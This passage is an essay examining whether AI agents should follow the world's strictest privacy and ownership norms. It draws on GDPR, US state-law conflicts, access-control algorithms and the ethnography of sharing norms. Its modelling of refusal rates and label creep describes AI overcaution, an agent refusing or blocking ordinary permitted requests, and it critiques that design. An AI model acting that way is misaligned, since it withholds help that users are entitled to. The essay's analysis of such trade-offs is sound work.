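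Askell and Carlsmith list privacy and intellectual property among the many values that Anthropic's models should weigh against one another. A firmer rule bars operators from using a model to collect data unlawfully from its users. Askell and Carlsmith also want the models to be welcome among people of many traditions and warn against flattening people's differences, which is hard to reconcile with following the strictest custom everywhere.

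Neither company tells its models to apply the world's strictest norm to everyone. The companies also have no rule about borrowing a relative's boat, so a model has to infer from context whether that is acceptable.

### Choosing to extend a rule, and having to

A company that follows European privacy law everywhere may be legally required to do so. The GDPR binds businesses established in the EU even when their customers live elsewhere, so a French company that gives Brazilians GDPR rights may be complying with the law rather than volunteering extra protection. Frankenreiter left websites run from the EU out of his US sample for this reason.

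The EU's AI Act makes a wider claim about copyright, a kind of ownership norm. According to recital 106, any provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market should have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, wherever the copying for training took place. The policy should cover rightsholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining. The stated aim is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's.

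A Californian developer that trains a model in California and sells it in Paris can't avoid this duty by showing that two standards would be cheaper. It could stay out of the EU or train a separate model for Europe. If it sells one model everywhere, users in Peru also get a model trained under European copyright rules. That looks like the Brussels effect, and nondivisibility partly explains it, but the developer hasn't adopted the rules voluntarily. The duty's reach beyond the EU is also open to argument, because it relies on a recital, which explains an act but doesn't create duties by itself.

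A company can more easily withdraw a protection it chose to give than one the law requires. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American company. Some commentators think it did so to avoid European enforcement on those users' behalf.

A published promise can still bind a company. Facebook said in 2018 that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned it on. Users in the EU did have to turn it on, but Facebook switched it on automatically for many Americans. The US government included this in a complaint against Facebook, which led to a $5 billion settlement.

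But a company can change its promise, so a customer with no law to rely on could benefit from the strictest-rule default for years and then lose it.

### When the strictest region relaxes

European law may become less strict. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information someone could use to identify an individual wouldn't necessarily count as personal. The member states rejected that change. They announced their own position on October 21, 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

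The member states would keep the current definition and add standards for pseudonymised data. They would also allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with safeguards, and drop the consent requirement for certain cookies, including those that measure a site's audience. Irish ministers, who led the negotiations, say this will cut costs while keeping privacy standards high. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the same position as weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training.

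None of these changes is law yet. The European Parliament has to settle its position before final negotiations can start, and its members have proposed a great many amendments. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), a statement that the French human rights league signed in November, urges lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. According to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, Parliament has paused its talks because its largest political group is divided. Parliament approved changes to simplify the AI Act in June 2026, according to its *AI Act* (2026), but those are separate from the GDPR proposals.

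If the GDPR is the strictest rule on some point and the EU relaxes it, a literal reading of step 2 of the default would have agents follow the next strictest rule. An agent in Turkey would then give out more information because the EU changed its law.

The company could keep the old European rule instead. That would spare people a sudden loss of protection, but if it did this whenever a rule was relaxed, its agent would end up following the strictest norms anyone had ever held, including some that their own communities had dropped because they didn't work. Cookie consent may become an example, since the Commission wants fewer consent requests partly because people are tired of them.

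The company would do better to ask why the region relaxed its rule. If lawmakers found that the rule bothered people without protecting them, the company has a good reason to drop it too. If they mainly wanted to save businesses money, the risk to the person the data describes hasn't changed. Lower costs may be a good argument for the change, but they don't affect whether the woman minds her cousin knowing she is in Lisbon.

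Changing the law also doesn't necessarily change what people expect of one another. Someone in Munich who wants friends to ask before sharing her address will probably still want that after the Omnibus, whatever its rules on AI training.

The company also has to decide how to treat information the agent already has. The woman may have told the agent about her sister's illness only because the company had promised to follow the strictest rule. The company could keep that promise for everything she told the agent before the change was announced, and apply a looser rule to what she tells it afterward. To do that, the company needs a record of which promise was in force when she shared each piece of information.

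## How to tell which rule is strictest

An agent that follows the strictest rule from anywhere must first find that rule, whereas a company that copies the GDPR already knows which law it is copying. Step 2 of the default works only if there is a strictest rule, and sometimes there isn't one.

### Permitted sets

An agent could respond to a request in several ways, including doing nothing. Each norm set j allows some of these acts in the situation at hand and forbids the rest. The acts it allows form its permitted set, P_j. Norm set A is stricter than norm set B when P_B contains every act in P_A and at least one more.

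Which rule is stricter depends on which acts each one allows, not on how many. A village that allows two acts is stricter than one that allows ten only if the ten include both of those two. A higher number can make a rule stricter or looser. Raising the minimum age for borrowing a boat makes a rule stricter, but raising the maximum length of a loan makes it looser.

To obey n norm sets at once, the agent has to pick an act that all of them allow. Those acts form the intersection of the permitted sets:

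P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n.

Frankenreiter classifies the ways legal standards can differ. One standard may be nested inside another, two may overlap so that neither is stricter but some acts satisfy both, or they may be mutually exclusive. His categories work for customs as well as laws.

Many communities will have no norm about a given act, so the designer has to decide whether to treat the act as permitted or prohibited there. If it counts as permitted, the community adds no restriction to the global default. If it counts as prohibited, a community that has never thought about AI agents becomes the strictest in the world. Treating the act as permitted is the only workable choice, although it may let an agent do things that a community would have forbidden if anyone had asked.

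### One rule inside another

Suppose three villages have different norms about telling a cousin where someone is.

| Reply to the cousin | Village A | Village B | Village C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't discuss that" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| "She's away until Sunday" | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| "She's in Lisbon until Sunday" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Her live position on a map | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

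Village B permits everything village A permits, and village C permits everything B permits. The actions permitted in all three are therefore the ones A permits, so an agent that follows A's norm also complies with the other two. People in village A already live by this norm, so it is at least workable for them.

Frankenreiter notes that a rule is the strictest if anything that complies with it also complies with all the others. The other rules don't have to be ranked among themselves, so A would still be the strictest even if B and C differed on maps and hotel names.

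American railways once had a choice much like the agent's. Arizona limited the length of trains for safety reasons, while neighbouring states had looser limits or none. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), the Supreme Court saw two ways for a railway to comply. A railway could break up its trains at the border and reassemble them on the other side, or it could keep every train within the lowest limit on its route. *Bibb Balancing*, by the law professors Knoll and Mason (2023), uses this and other Supreme Court cases to study what happens when states regulate the same thing differently.

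A railway that runs short trains everywhere is applying the strictest rule as its default. This works because short trains are legal in every state, but it makes the railway less efficient in states that don't require them. The Court thought Arizona's limit gave at most a "slight and dubious advantage" in safety, and struck it down.

### Overlapping rules

Village D lends boats only to relatives, who can borrow them for as long as they like. Village E lends boats to anyone, but for no more than a day.

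| Act | Village D | Village E | Allowed by both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't lend | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Lend to a cousin for a day | Allowed | Allowed | Yes |
| Lend to a cousin for a month | Allowed | Forbidden | No |
| Lend to a neighbour for a day | Forbidden | Allowed | No |
| Lend to a neighbour for a month | Forbidden | Forbidden | No |

Neither village is stricter than the other, so step 2 of the default can't be applied literally. Frankenreiter's solution is to treat all the rules combined as the strictest standard. The agent would then lend only to relatives and only for a day. The cousin would get the boat on Saturday, but under a rule that neither village has.

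An agent that follows both villages' restrictions denies its users the freedom that came with each one. People in D may manage without their neighbours' boats because a brother will lend them one for the whole summer. People in E may accept short loans because they can borrow from anyone on the quay.

A third village, F, lends boats to neighbours but never to relatives, because such loans have started too many family quarrels. The only act that all three villages' rules allow is not lending, so the agent never lends a boat, even though people in all three villages do.

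The result also depends on how finely the agent describes its options. If it treats "lending" as a single act and forbids any act that a village sometimes forbids, the cousin loses the boat even when the agent considers only D and E. A finer description leaves more acts that every village permits, but someone has to find out what each village thinks about lending to cousins or neighbours, and for days or months. The default was attractive partly because it seemed to spare the company this research.

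### Mutually exclusive rules

In the 1950s Illinois required trucks on its highways to have curved mudflaps. Every other state allowed straight ones, and some required them. The table compares Illinois with a state that required straight mudflaps.

| What the trucker does | Illinois | The other state |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with curved mudflaps | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Drives with straight mudflaps | Forbidden | Allowed |
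| Drives with no mudflaps | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Leaves the truck in the depot | Allowed | Allowed |

No single set of mudflaps satisfies both states' laws. Truckers could still comply by stopping at the border to weld on new mudflaps, or by driving around Illinois. The laws conflict only for truckers who want to use the same equipment everywhere, and a company that gives its agent one worldwide rule is in the same position.

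Knoll and Mason call the cost of such differences a mismatch burden, meaning the part of the cost of crossing a border that would disappear if every state adopted the same rule. They say the cost of complying with one more state's rule can range from zero, if the new rule is neither stricter than the others nor incompatible with them, to infinite, if the rules are mutually exclusive.

An earlier draft of *Unbundling Undue Burdens* (Knoll and Mason, 2021) distinguishes three ways that differences between states' rules can affect a market. The "California effect" works like the Brussels effect, with a strict state in place of the EU. Under the "Delaware effect", states compete for business by relaxing their rules. The "Balkans effect" occurs when neither rule is stricter and no single product can satisfy both, so the market splits. The strictest-rule default relies on something like the California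 effect, and it doesn't solve the problem of the Balkans effect.

In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court resolved a conflict between state mudflap rules without asking which was stricter. It used the other states' rules as its benchmark and asked whether Illinois's curved mudflaps were enough of an improvement on straight ones to justify the burden. The evidence was "far too inconclusive", so Illinois lost. Knoll and Mason point out that the Court attributed the whole burden to Illinois, although it takes at least two states to create a mismatch.

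The Supreme Court doesn't always make a state follow the rule most other states use. In *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. Bair* (1978), Iowa divided companies' taxable income by one formula, while the other 44 states with an income tax used another. The Court let Iowa keep its formula and left any uniform rule to Congress. An agent could follow the most common norm when no norm is strictest, but its designer would then be choosing whose norm to override and would need a reason beyond caution to justify that choice.

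A rule's permitted set also doesn't show why the rule exists. Knoll and Mason report that Paul Powell, the legislator who introduced the Illinois mudflap bill, had taken bribes to do so. When he died in 1970, he owned 17,000 shares in a company that made curved mudflaps. If the other states had allowed both curved and straight mudflaps, the Illinois rule would have been the strictest in the country, and a trucking company that followed the strictest rule everywhere would have put curved mudflaps on all its trucks.

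Well-meant safety rules can also be incompatible. *Bounding Extraterritoriality* (Knoll and Mason, 2023) reports that California required flame retardants in products such as mattresses and children's pyjamas, and that the chemicals later proved seriously harmful to health and the environment. If another state had banned those chemicals, no mattress could have met both rules, though each would have looked strict and protective.

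### How a European court dealt with a mismatch

In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, as Knoll and Mason describe it, France allowed at most 20% alcohol in fruit liqueurs and Germany required at least 25%, so no liqueur could meet both rules. The European Court of Justice ruled that a product lawfully made in one member state could generally be sold in the others, a principle called mutual recognition. It did not try to decide which country was stricter.

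Mutual recognition means deciding whose rule applies instead of searching for the strictest one. It assumes that both countries' rules serve roughly the same purpose, so a German who buys a French liqueur is still adequately protected. A country can insist on its own rule if the other country's rule fails to address an important interest, though the court reads this exception narrowly.

The boat case doesn't fit that assumption well, because the norm of owner's consent protects the woman and the norm of sharing with kin protects her cousin. Treating one norm as a substitute for the other would leave one person's interest unprotected.

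American law has no general principle of mutual recognition. Knoll, Mason and Schoen (2025), in *Regulatory Mismatches in the United States and the European Union*, describe the American approach as emphasising state autonomy, partly because autonomy lets states experiment. A similar argument could be made for leaving villages to their own customs about boats.

### Why one duty to act matters so much

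Even in *Bibb*, a trucker could comply with every state's law by leaving the truck in the depot, as the last row of the mudflap table shows. That option was legal but useless to the trucker.

The same is true wherever all the norms are prohibitions. A prohibition tells people not to do something, or not to do it without meeting some condition, and someone who does nothing obeys it. So doing nothing belongs to every permitted set and therefore to their intersection. **If all norms are prohibitions, the strictest-rule default always returns an answer, even if the answer is to do nothing.**

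**A single duty to act removes that guarantee.** In the boat case, the norm of sharing with kin requires sending the code by the end of Saturday, so it rules out doing nothing. The norm of owner's consent forbids sending the code. No option satisfies both norms, so the default can't be applied.

A duty doesn't always cause this problem. If a village requires people to acknowledge messages from relatives, the agent can probably reply "I've passed this on" without offending anyone elsewhere. The default still works as long as every other set of norms allows some way of carrying out the duty, but the designer has to check each set, which isn't necessary when all the rules are prohibitions.

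An agent still does something when its calculation returns no answer. If the software reports an error, the key box stays shut, which is the same result as applying the owner's-consent norm, although nothing in the calculation favoured that norm. A designer who wants to treat the two norms equally has to write a separate rule for this case.

The designer could also restore the guarantee of an answer by counting only prohibitions, not duties. But the default would then no longer be the strictest norm held anywhere, because it would leave out the expectation of sharing found in many communities.

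### How restrictions add up

Suppose that each of n norm sets forbids some act with probability q, independently of the others. One norm set allows the act with probability 1 − q, so all of them allow it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one forbids it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 2%, an act that almost every community accepts soon becomes one that the agent refuses.

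| Number of norm sets (n) | Chance that at least one forbids the act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 190 | 98% |

There are roughly 190 countries, and many more communities with their own customs. If each community independently had a 98% chance of accepting any given act, about 36 of 100 acts would be accepted by all communities in a group of 50, and about two would be accepted by all in a group of 190.

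The formula also shows how easily a duty in one village can conflict with a ban in another. If one village requires its people to lend, and each of 189 others has an independent 2% chance of forbidding that loan, the chance that at least one forbids it is again about 98%. If the first village accepts nothing less than the loan, no action can then satisfy both rules, so the default can't be applied.

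Most rules don't accumulate like this, because they apply only to people and things with some connection to the place. In *Bounding Extraterritoriality*, Knoll and Mason propose testing whether a state regulates too broadly by imagining that every state regulated on the same basis. If every state regulated the eggs produced or sold there, an egg that crossed a border would be subject to two states' rules and a local egg to only one. Knoll and Mason would make each state choose between regulating production and regulating sale. Under the strictest-rule default, even a loan between two cousins in the same village is subject to all n norm sets.

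### Real norms are correlated

The figures in the table are too high for the real world because communities borrow norms from one another. If one community forbids an act, its neighbours are more likely to forbid it too, so the prohibitions cover fewer acts.

If 190 countries fall into 20 groups whose members always agree, the agent faces only 20 independent sets of norms. With q still at 2%, the chance that at least one country forbids a given act falls from 98% to about 33%.

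Acts also differ in how controversial they are. Suppose 90% of acts are acceptable everywhere, and each community has a 20% chance of forbidding any one of the rest. The average chance of a prohibition is still 2%. But across 50 communities, the chance that at least one forbids a randomly chosen act is about 10%, rather than the roughly 64% it would be if every act had the same 2% chance, because only 10% of acts are controversial.

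The agent still refuses practically every act in the controversial 10%. Those acts probably include lending a boat and telling a relative where someone is, and people are likely to ask an agent about such things often. The agent could therefore have a low refusal rate across all possible acts but a high one for the requests on which communities differ.

Nobody seems to have measured q for ownership and privacy norms across a large number of communities, so these are illustrations, not estimates. They show that to predict how often its agent will refuse, a company needs to know both the average strictness of the world's norms and how much those norms resemble one another.

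### Deny-overrides

Computer security has long had a version of the veto. XACML is a standard language in which organisations write rules about who may open which files or records. Rules that apply to the same request may conflict, so the standard includes "combining algorithms" to resolve the conflict. Under the deny-overrides algorithm, a single "deny" outweighs any number of "permits".

A hospital might have one rule that lets nurses read the records of patients on their ward, and another that stops employees from reading their own relatives' records. When a nurse's brother is admitted to her ward, the first rule permits access and the second denies it. Deny-overrides keeps the record closed to her, which is presumably what the hospital wants, and a colleague can look after him.

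Deny-overrides works well here because the hospital wrote both rules, can see when they clash and can rewrite them. The hospital can also choose a different algorithm for each group of rules. Under permit-overrides, one "permit" is enough to allow access, and under first-applicable, the first rule that applies decides the result. A company that adopts the strictest-rule default instead applies deny-overrides to everything.

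XACML also avoids the problem of the empty intersection, because its rules determine only whether to grant access, and the system can always refuse. The standard does have "obligations", such as recording each access, but these are attached to a decision. If the system can't carry out an obligation attached to a "permit", it must not grant access. In the boat example, however, the norm forbids refusing a relative who has a claim.

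### Label creep

Deny-overrides becomes more restrictive as an organisation adds rules. An agent can also become more restrictive while the rules stay the same, because it keeps combining information.

This has a precedent in information-flow control, a set of techniques for tracking who may learn what from a computer program. Each piece of data carries a label, which in a simple system is a list of permitted readers. When the program combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. This is again an intersection, so combining data can shorten the list but never lengthen it. As a program runs, its data tends to collect more and more restrictive labels until hardly anyone may read the output, which is known as label creep.

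Suppose the woman's agent has a calendar entry about her sister's hospital stay, which only the two sisters may read. It also has an invoice for work on the boat, which the woman, her cousin and the boatyard may read. On Monday the agent uses both to write a to-do list. Only the woman may read both sources, so only she may read the to-do list. On Thursday the agent uses the to-do list to write to the boatyard, asking it to finish the hull by Saturday. The message inherits the to-do list's label, so the agent can't send it, even though everything in it came from the boatyard's own invoice.

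Labels can carry over to decisions as well as text. If the agent turns the cousin down because the calendar shows that the woman is abroad, the refusal depends on her whereabouts. This is a more general form of the leak from one request to the other. A strict system would give the refusal the same label as the calendar entry, which might prevent the agent from telling him even that the answer is no.

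Designers of these systems deal with label creep through declassification, which lets an authorised person or a trusted part of the program loosen a label. For example, the agent could check that the message to the boatyard mentions only the hull and then release it. Deciding which releases are safe is the hard part, because a mistake defeats the purpose of the labels.

The strictest-rule default makes sharing harder because each fact starts with the shortest list of readers that any community would give it. If nobody loosens these restrictions, an agent that keeps notes for years will be able to share less and less of what it writes, even if no community adopts a new privacy norm.

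## Duties to share and rights to exclude

Real neighbours can disagree about ownership as sharply as the imaginary villages do. In two villages on the Motaba river, in the Republic of the Congo, BaYaka foragers live beside Bandongo fisher-farmers. BaYaka are obliged to share what they have, and others have a right to ask for it, while Bandongo treat resources as a family's private property. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) studied how children there learn to share within their own group and with the other one.

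### Neighbours with different norms

BaYaka hunters divide a kill by fixed rules, and households send out cooked food according to kinship, need and who lives nearby. The BaYaka believe that someone who fails to share may anger the forest and endanger everyone's food. Adults seldom single out an offender. They blame poor hunting on poor sharing, or mock selfishness in public speeches and skits.

Bandongo families barter with one another or sell, and they keep track of debts. They also have duties to particular relatives, such as elders and in-laws, and they share more widely at funerals and other community events. A family that has far more than its neighbours risks an accusation of witchcraft, which discourages hoarding. Bandongo norms are therefore closer to the owner's-consent norm in the boat case, but they don't allow an owner to refuse everybody.

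The two groups also share with each other, mostly through exchange. A BaYaka man who hunts for a Bandongo gun owner receives the animal's head, tail and guts, plus an agreed gift, such as a headlamp. If one side leaves a debt unpaid, the village chief may step in.

Lew-Levy and colleagues interviewed 66 adults about how they had learned to share, and asked 119 children whether they knew how. They also ran a version of the Dictator Game in which each player could keep two sweets, or keep one and give one away. Players made this choice once with an anonymous recipient from their own group and once with a recipient from the other group. After exclusions, the game had 179 players, from five-year-olds to adults.

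The researchers had predicted that children would share like adults within their own group before they did so across groups. The data didn't support this. The estimated probability that sharing within the group matured earlier was 43% for Bandongo and 57% for BaYaka, both close to even. The adults' choices were also similar. The table shows the estimated chance that an adult gave a sweet away, with 89% intervals in brackets.

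| Adults | To someone from their own group | To someone from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Bandongo | 45% (29–61%) | 36% (23–50%) |
| BaYaka | 40% (26–54%) | 40% (26–56%) |

A reader couldn't tell from these figures alone that one group has a much more demanding sharing norm. But the researchers didn't design the game to compare generosity, and they doubt that giving sweets to a stranger reflects how people share with neighbours they know. The evidence that the norms differ comes from ethnography, in which researchers live with people for long periods, watching them and talking to them. A company that mapped ownership norms with a quick experiment might have put both groups in the same norm set.

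Collecting what people say about their norms could also mislead a company. Of the 35 Bandongo adults, 22 said they had learned to share within their group mainly through instruction, compared with four of the 31 BaYaka. Most BaYaka had learned by watching and copying. Lew-Levy and colleagues suggest that Bandongo norms need more explaining because they depend more on who is asking. If so, an agent that learns norms from text will probably learn the Bandongo ones more easily, because people put them into words more often.

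### The boat on the Motaba

Suppose the woman keeps her boat in one of these villages. The ethnography covers food and labour in more detail than boats, so the answers below are guesses about how each group would extend its norms.

| Who asks for the idle boat | Under BaYaka norms | Under Bandongo norms |
|---|---|---|
| Her cousin | Lend it | Depends on whether he belongs to the family that owns it |
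| Her father-in-law | Lend it | Probably lend it, because she has duties to in-laws |
| A neighbour from another family | Lend it | Agree on a price or a favour in return |

If the father-in-law asks, both sets of norms favour lending, so an agent serving only these villages would have no conflict to resolve. If the neighbour asks, refusing or charging him would breach the BaYaka norm, and lending to him for free would depart from the Bandongo one. The intersection is empty again, this time between people who may live within shouting distance of each other.

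Knowing where the boat is doesn't help the agent, because both groups live in the same village. Location does affect food sharing, though. BaYaka told the researchers that in the forest they share food with each person until it runs out, while in the village they share less and everyone eats at home. The same BaYaka user could therefore expect her agent to be more generous at a forest camp than at her house.

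### Sharing on demand

Anthropologists call this "demand sharing", a term from Peterson's *Demand Sharing* (1993). He argued that much of the sharing among foragers happens because someone demands it, not because the giver offers. A demand can test a relationship or assert a right as well as obtain food. It may also be unspoken, as when people hang around while someone else is cooking.

*Sharing* (Widlok 2013) goes further and treats demand sharing as the typical form of sharing. Widlok describes several cases from his fieldwork with ≠Akhoe Hai//om people in northern Namibia. In one, a man took one of three onions that had just arrived for somebody else, explained that he needed it for a sauce, and walked off. The recipient complained and then gave up. In another, a visitor hinted repeatedly that she was hungry, got nothing, and left. A little later another woman arrived, loudly demanded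 food and helped herself from a plate.

Widlok found no single factor that predicted who would get a share. Kinship and the way people talked both mattered, and people who weren't there in person were much less likely to receive anything. It is therefore uncertain whether the norm covers a request sent by text. The cousin isn't present, and the agent can't feel awkward about turning him down. People who would hand him a boat key at the door might not think they owed him one if he only sent a message.

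James Woodburn, who studied Hadza foragers in Tanzania, argued in 1998 that sharing is not a form of exchange. Widlok explains that Woodburn meant sharing need not rest on a particular kin obligation and doesn't create a lasting debt. An agent could therefore lend the boat and still get the norm wrong by logging the loan and telling the cousin a month later that he owed the woman a favour. It would then be treating him more as a Bandongo trading partner than as a BaYaka relative.

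Anthropologists disagree about how common demand sharing is. Jon Altman, in Musharbash and Barber's collection *Ethnography & the Production of Anthropological Knowledge* (2011), points out that Peterson had no measure of how often people gave on demand and how often they gave unasked. He complains that later writers turned Peterson's "much sharing" into something like "all sharing". Among the Kuninjku people of northern Australia, with whom Altman has worked since 1979, people make direct demands mainly of close kin and those they live with, and a man can't demand anything from his mother-in-law. Most sharing happens when hunters divide the game, and people sometimes carry meat a long way to relatives who never asked for it.

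A company could also easily overstate the Kuninjku duty to share by recording it as "this community must give relatives whatever they ask for". An agent that followed this rule would give away things that nobody there expects it to give.

### Owning things and hiding them

People who share on demand still own things. In an encyclopedia entry also called *Sharing*, Widlok (2021) discusses Fred Myers's fieldwork with Pintupi people in Australia. The fruit and small game that Pintupi foragers brought back to camp belonged to particular people, whose rights came from work, kinship or a connection to the land. Everyone then negotiated over the food, so these rights didn't settle who would eat it. A Pintupi man called Jimmy also taught Myers to hide some of his belongings to avoid constant requests.

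*Hide and Seek a Share* (Widlok 2023) describes a Namibian man, Tsab, who puts most of the tobacco he receives in a tin and some in a pouch. When neighbours ask for tobacco, he brings out the pouch and gives them smaller and smaller amounts. Widlok takes the hidden supply as proof of how strong the norm of sharing is, since Tsab has to hide his tobacco because he would find it very hard to refuse once people could see it.

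Hiding can also be a sign that people find a norm burdensome. Eirik Saethre's chapter in Musharbash and Barber describes Lajamanu, a Warlpiri community in northern Australia, where people generally think it rude to refuse a relative food that they have with them. One woman, Daisy, spent more than $300 on groceries for a household with five children. Outside the shop she gave a relative bread and meat, then complained that people asked her too often. Other residents buy takeaway meals partly because they can hide them and eat in private. Poverty adds to the pressure, since many people run out of money before the next payday.

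These practices make the woman's ownership norm depend on her privacy norm. If relatives can claim only what they know about, telling the cousin "the boat is free all weekend" puts her under an obligation she could otherwise have avoided. An agent that is open about her belongings and generous with them will give away more than she would. An agent that keeps everything secret lets her avoid sharing altogether, which her community may not tolerate.

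She may also handle requests in ways her agent can't. Altman writes that Kuninjku people would sooner make up a story than refuse outright, and that their relatives accept this to some extent. An agent can't do this if its company has trained it not to lie. It could say it can't discuss the boat, but the cousin would probably take that as a blunt refusal, which a made-up story is supposed to spare him.

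### Claims, liberties and powers

Hohfeld's vocabulary can describe exactly how the two boat norms differ. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, Hohfeld (1913) complained that lawyers used "right" for several different things. He separated them and matched each with a position that somebody else must hold. He was writing about law, but his categories also work for customs. The table applies them to the boat under the owner's-consent norm.

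| One person has | The other person has | In the boat case |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | The woman has a claim that her cousin stay off the boat, so he has a duty to stay off it |
| A liberty, which Hohfeld calls a "privilege" | No claim | She is at liberty to refuse him, so he has no claim to a loan |
| A power | A liability, meaning that someone else can change his position | By saying yes, she can end his duty to stay off |
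| An immunity | A disability, meaning that he lacks the power | He can't end that duty by himself |

Under the norm of sharing with kin, the cousin has a claim to the idle boat and the woman has a duty to let him use it, so she has lost her liberty to refuse. If the norm is sharing on demand, he also has a power that she has under the other norm, because he can change what she owes him just by asking. Until he asks, she has no duty to lend the boat and may even be free to hide the key.

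The owner's-consent norm therefore restricts the taker, here the cousin, and lets the woman who holds the boat decide as she likes. The sharing norm restricts the woman and lets the cousin decide whether he wants the boat. Someone who calls the owner's-consent norm "stricter" is counting only the restrictions on the cousin.

Some generous norms don't create this problem. A third community might have a norm of free taking, under which a cousin may use an idle boat but nobody owes him help getting it.

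| Norm | The cousin's position after he asks | May the agent withhold the code? | May it send the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | Duty to stay off until she agrees | Yes | No |
| Free taking | Liberty to use the boat if he can get to it | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing on demand | Claim to use the boat | No | Yes |

An agent that withholds the code complies with a rule that requires the owner's consent and also with one that lets the cousin take without asking, because permission to take doesn't oblige anyone to help. If the owner must share on demand, however, withholding the code violates the cousin's claim, and releasing it without the owner's consent violates the consent rule. The strictest-rule default therefore gives an answer only when the cousin has a liberty to take rather than a claim to receive.

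That is hard to find out by watching people. The man who took the onion may have had a claim to it, or may only have been free to take it if nobody stopped him, and an observer would see the same thing in either case. A company that knows only that cousins in some village regularly use each other's boats can't tell which norm they follow. It would have to learn whether, when an owner locks his boat away, people blame him or tell the cousin that he was unlucky.

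### Who counts as the owner

An agent told to ask the owner also has to know who the owner is, and people disagree about this too. Bandongo and BaYaka inherit overlapping stretches of forest. A Bandongo man told Lew-Levy and colleagues that a BaYaka person had discovered his village and its ponds, and that BaYaka "are in reality the owners". BaYaka see Bandongo as people who claim parts of the forest as their own.

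The man was appealing to first possession, the idea that a thing belongs to whoever found or held it first. A rival idea gives it to whoever worked on it. The psychologist Patricia Kanngiesser and various coauthors have tested both with children from several countries. Li, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic*, summarise the results:

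- In one experiment, British three- and four-year-olds made models out of someone else's clay, and someone else made models out of theirs. Most of the children said that a model belonged to the person who had made it.
- Another experiment compared British and Japanese children of the same ages. The British children were more likely to side with the maker against the original possessor. The Japanese children showed no such tendency.
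- Four-year-olds in Britain, China and Japan watched videos in which a person and a robot handled the same sheet of paper. In all three countries, they gave the paper to whichever had held it first. When the second one drew a picture on it, most British children gave it to the one who drew, while Chinese and Japanese children favoured neither.
- German children used first possession by the age of five. Kikuyu children in East Africa didn't do so until they were nine.

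These differences are easy to overinterpret. Li and colleagues ran experiments with more than 400 Chinese children aged three to six. In their stories, one character found a shell or a piece of wood, and another turned it into a whistle or a carved falcon. Three-year-olds gave the object to the finder. In the first experiment, four-year-olds were split, and five- and six-year-olds gave it to the maker. The Chinese four-year-olds who had favoured neither side in the video experiment may therefore have been part-way through a change that British children go through earlier. The children didn't think that just playing with the object made it someone's own.

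In a study that Li and colleagues cite, however, Argentine children aged four to eight favoured the finder over the maker. In another, American children and adults thought that a boy who carved a borrowed block of wood into an eagle hadn't become its owner. That may be because the story said who owned the wood at the start, whereas nobody owned the shell before someone found it. The experiments show that people weigh possession and work differently depending on their age, their country and the story, but not what adults in Kunming or Nairobi think about boats.

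Now suppose the woman found her boat as a wreck on the beach, and her cousin spent two winters rebuilding it. He needs her consent to take it out on Saturday if their community treats the finder as the owner, but she needs his if it treats the rebuilder as the owner. A designer who wants the strictest rule could make the agent get consent from anyone who might be the owner. Each cousin could then veto the other's trip, although under either norm one of them could sail without asking.

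Even first possession can be disputed. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case from 1805, one man was chasing a fox when another killed it and took it away. The court gave the fox to the man who killed it. The other man had seen it first and done most of the work, so he could have claimed the fox on both grounds.

### Tax records, Indigenous data and copyright

Whether a rule favours sharing or exclusion matters for information as well as boats. Norway publishes an annual tax list, in which people can look up a neighbour's income, wealth and tax. In the United States, federal law makes tax returns confidential, and an official who wilfully discloses one without authority commits a crime.

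The woman's own agent can comply with both countries' rules by keeping quiet, because the Norwegian practice allows people to discuss what is on the list but doesn't oblige her to send her cousin her tax figures. An agent that works for the Norwegian tax authority can't do the same, because the authority has a duty to publish the list. If the agent followed the American rule and withheld the list, it would make the authority break Norwegian law.

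Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to see who has looked them up in the public tax lists. This protects the person listed by revealing who searched. A rule that allowed anonymous searches would protect the searcher's privacy more and the listed person's less, so "the strictest privacy rule" is ambiguous unless it specifies whose privacy it protects.

Applying an ownership rule to data about Indigenous peoples requires deciding who the owner is. Under a rule of individual consent, each person decides what happens to her own data. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which recognise the authority of Indigenous peoples over data about them, including data about their lands and knowledge.

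An agent could often respect both individual and collective rules by asking both the person and the community for consent. If a woman wants to give researchers recordings of her grandmother's ceremonial songs, the agent would check with her and with the community. This is stricter than either rule alone, but it works unless one side has a claim to receive something. Suppose a community's health council needs its members' records to plan a clinic, and one member objects. If the council's authority gives it a claim to the records, withholding that member's records breaches the collective norm, and handing them over breaches the individual one. The CARE principles don't give a council's claim automatic priority, so the agent would need to know how that community settles such disputes.

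Copyright rules for training AI models differ in a similar way. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access, without paying, unless the rightsholder has opted out. In December 2025 a committee set up by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence instead, in a working paper that was released for public comment and had no legal force. Rightsholders couldn't stop developers from training on lawfully accessed works, but developers would owe them royalties.

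| The work | EU law | The Indian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The author has reserved it | The developer needs permission | The developer may use it but must pay |
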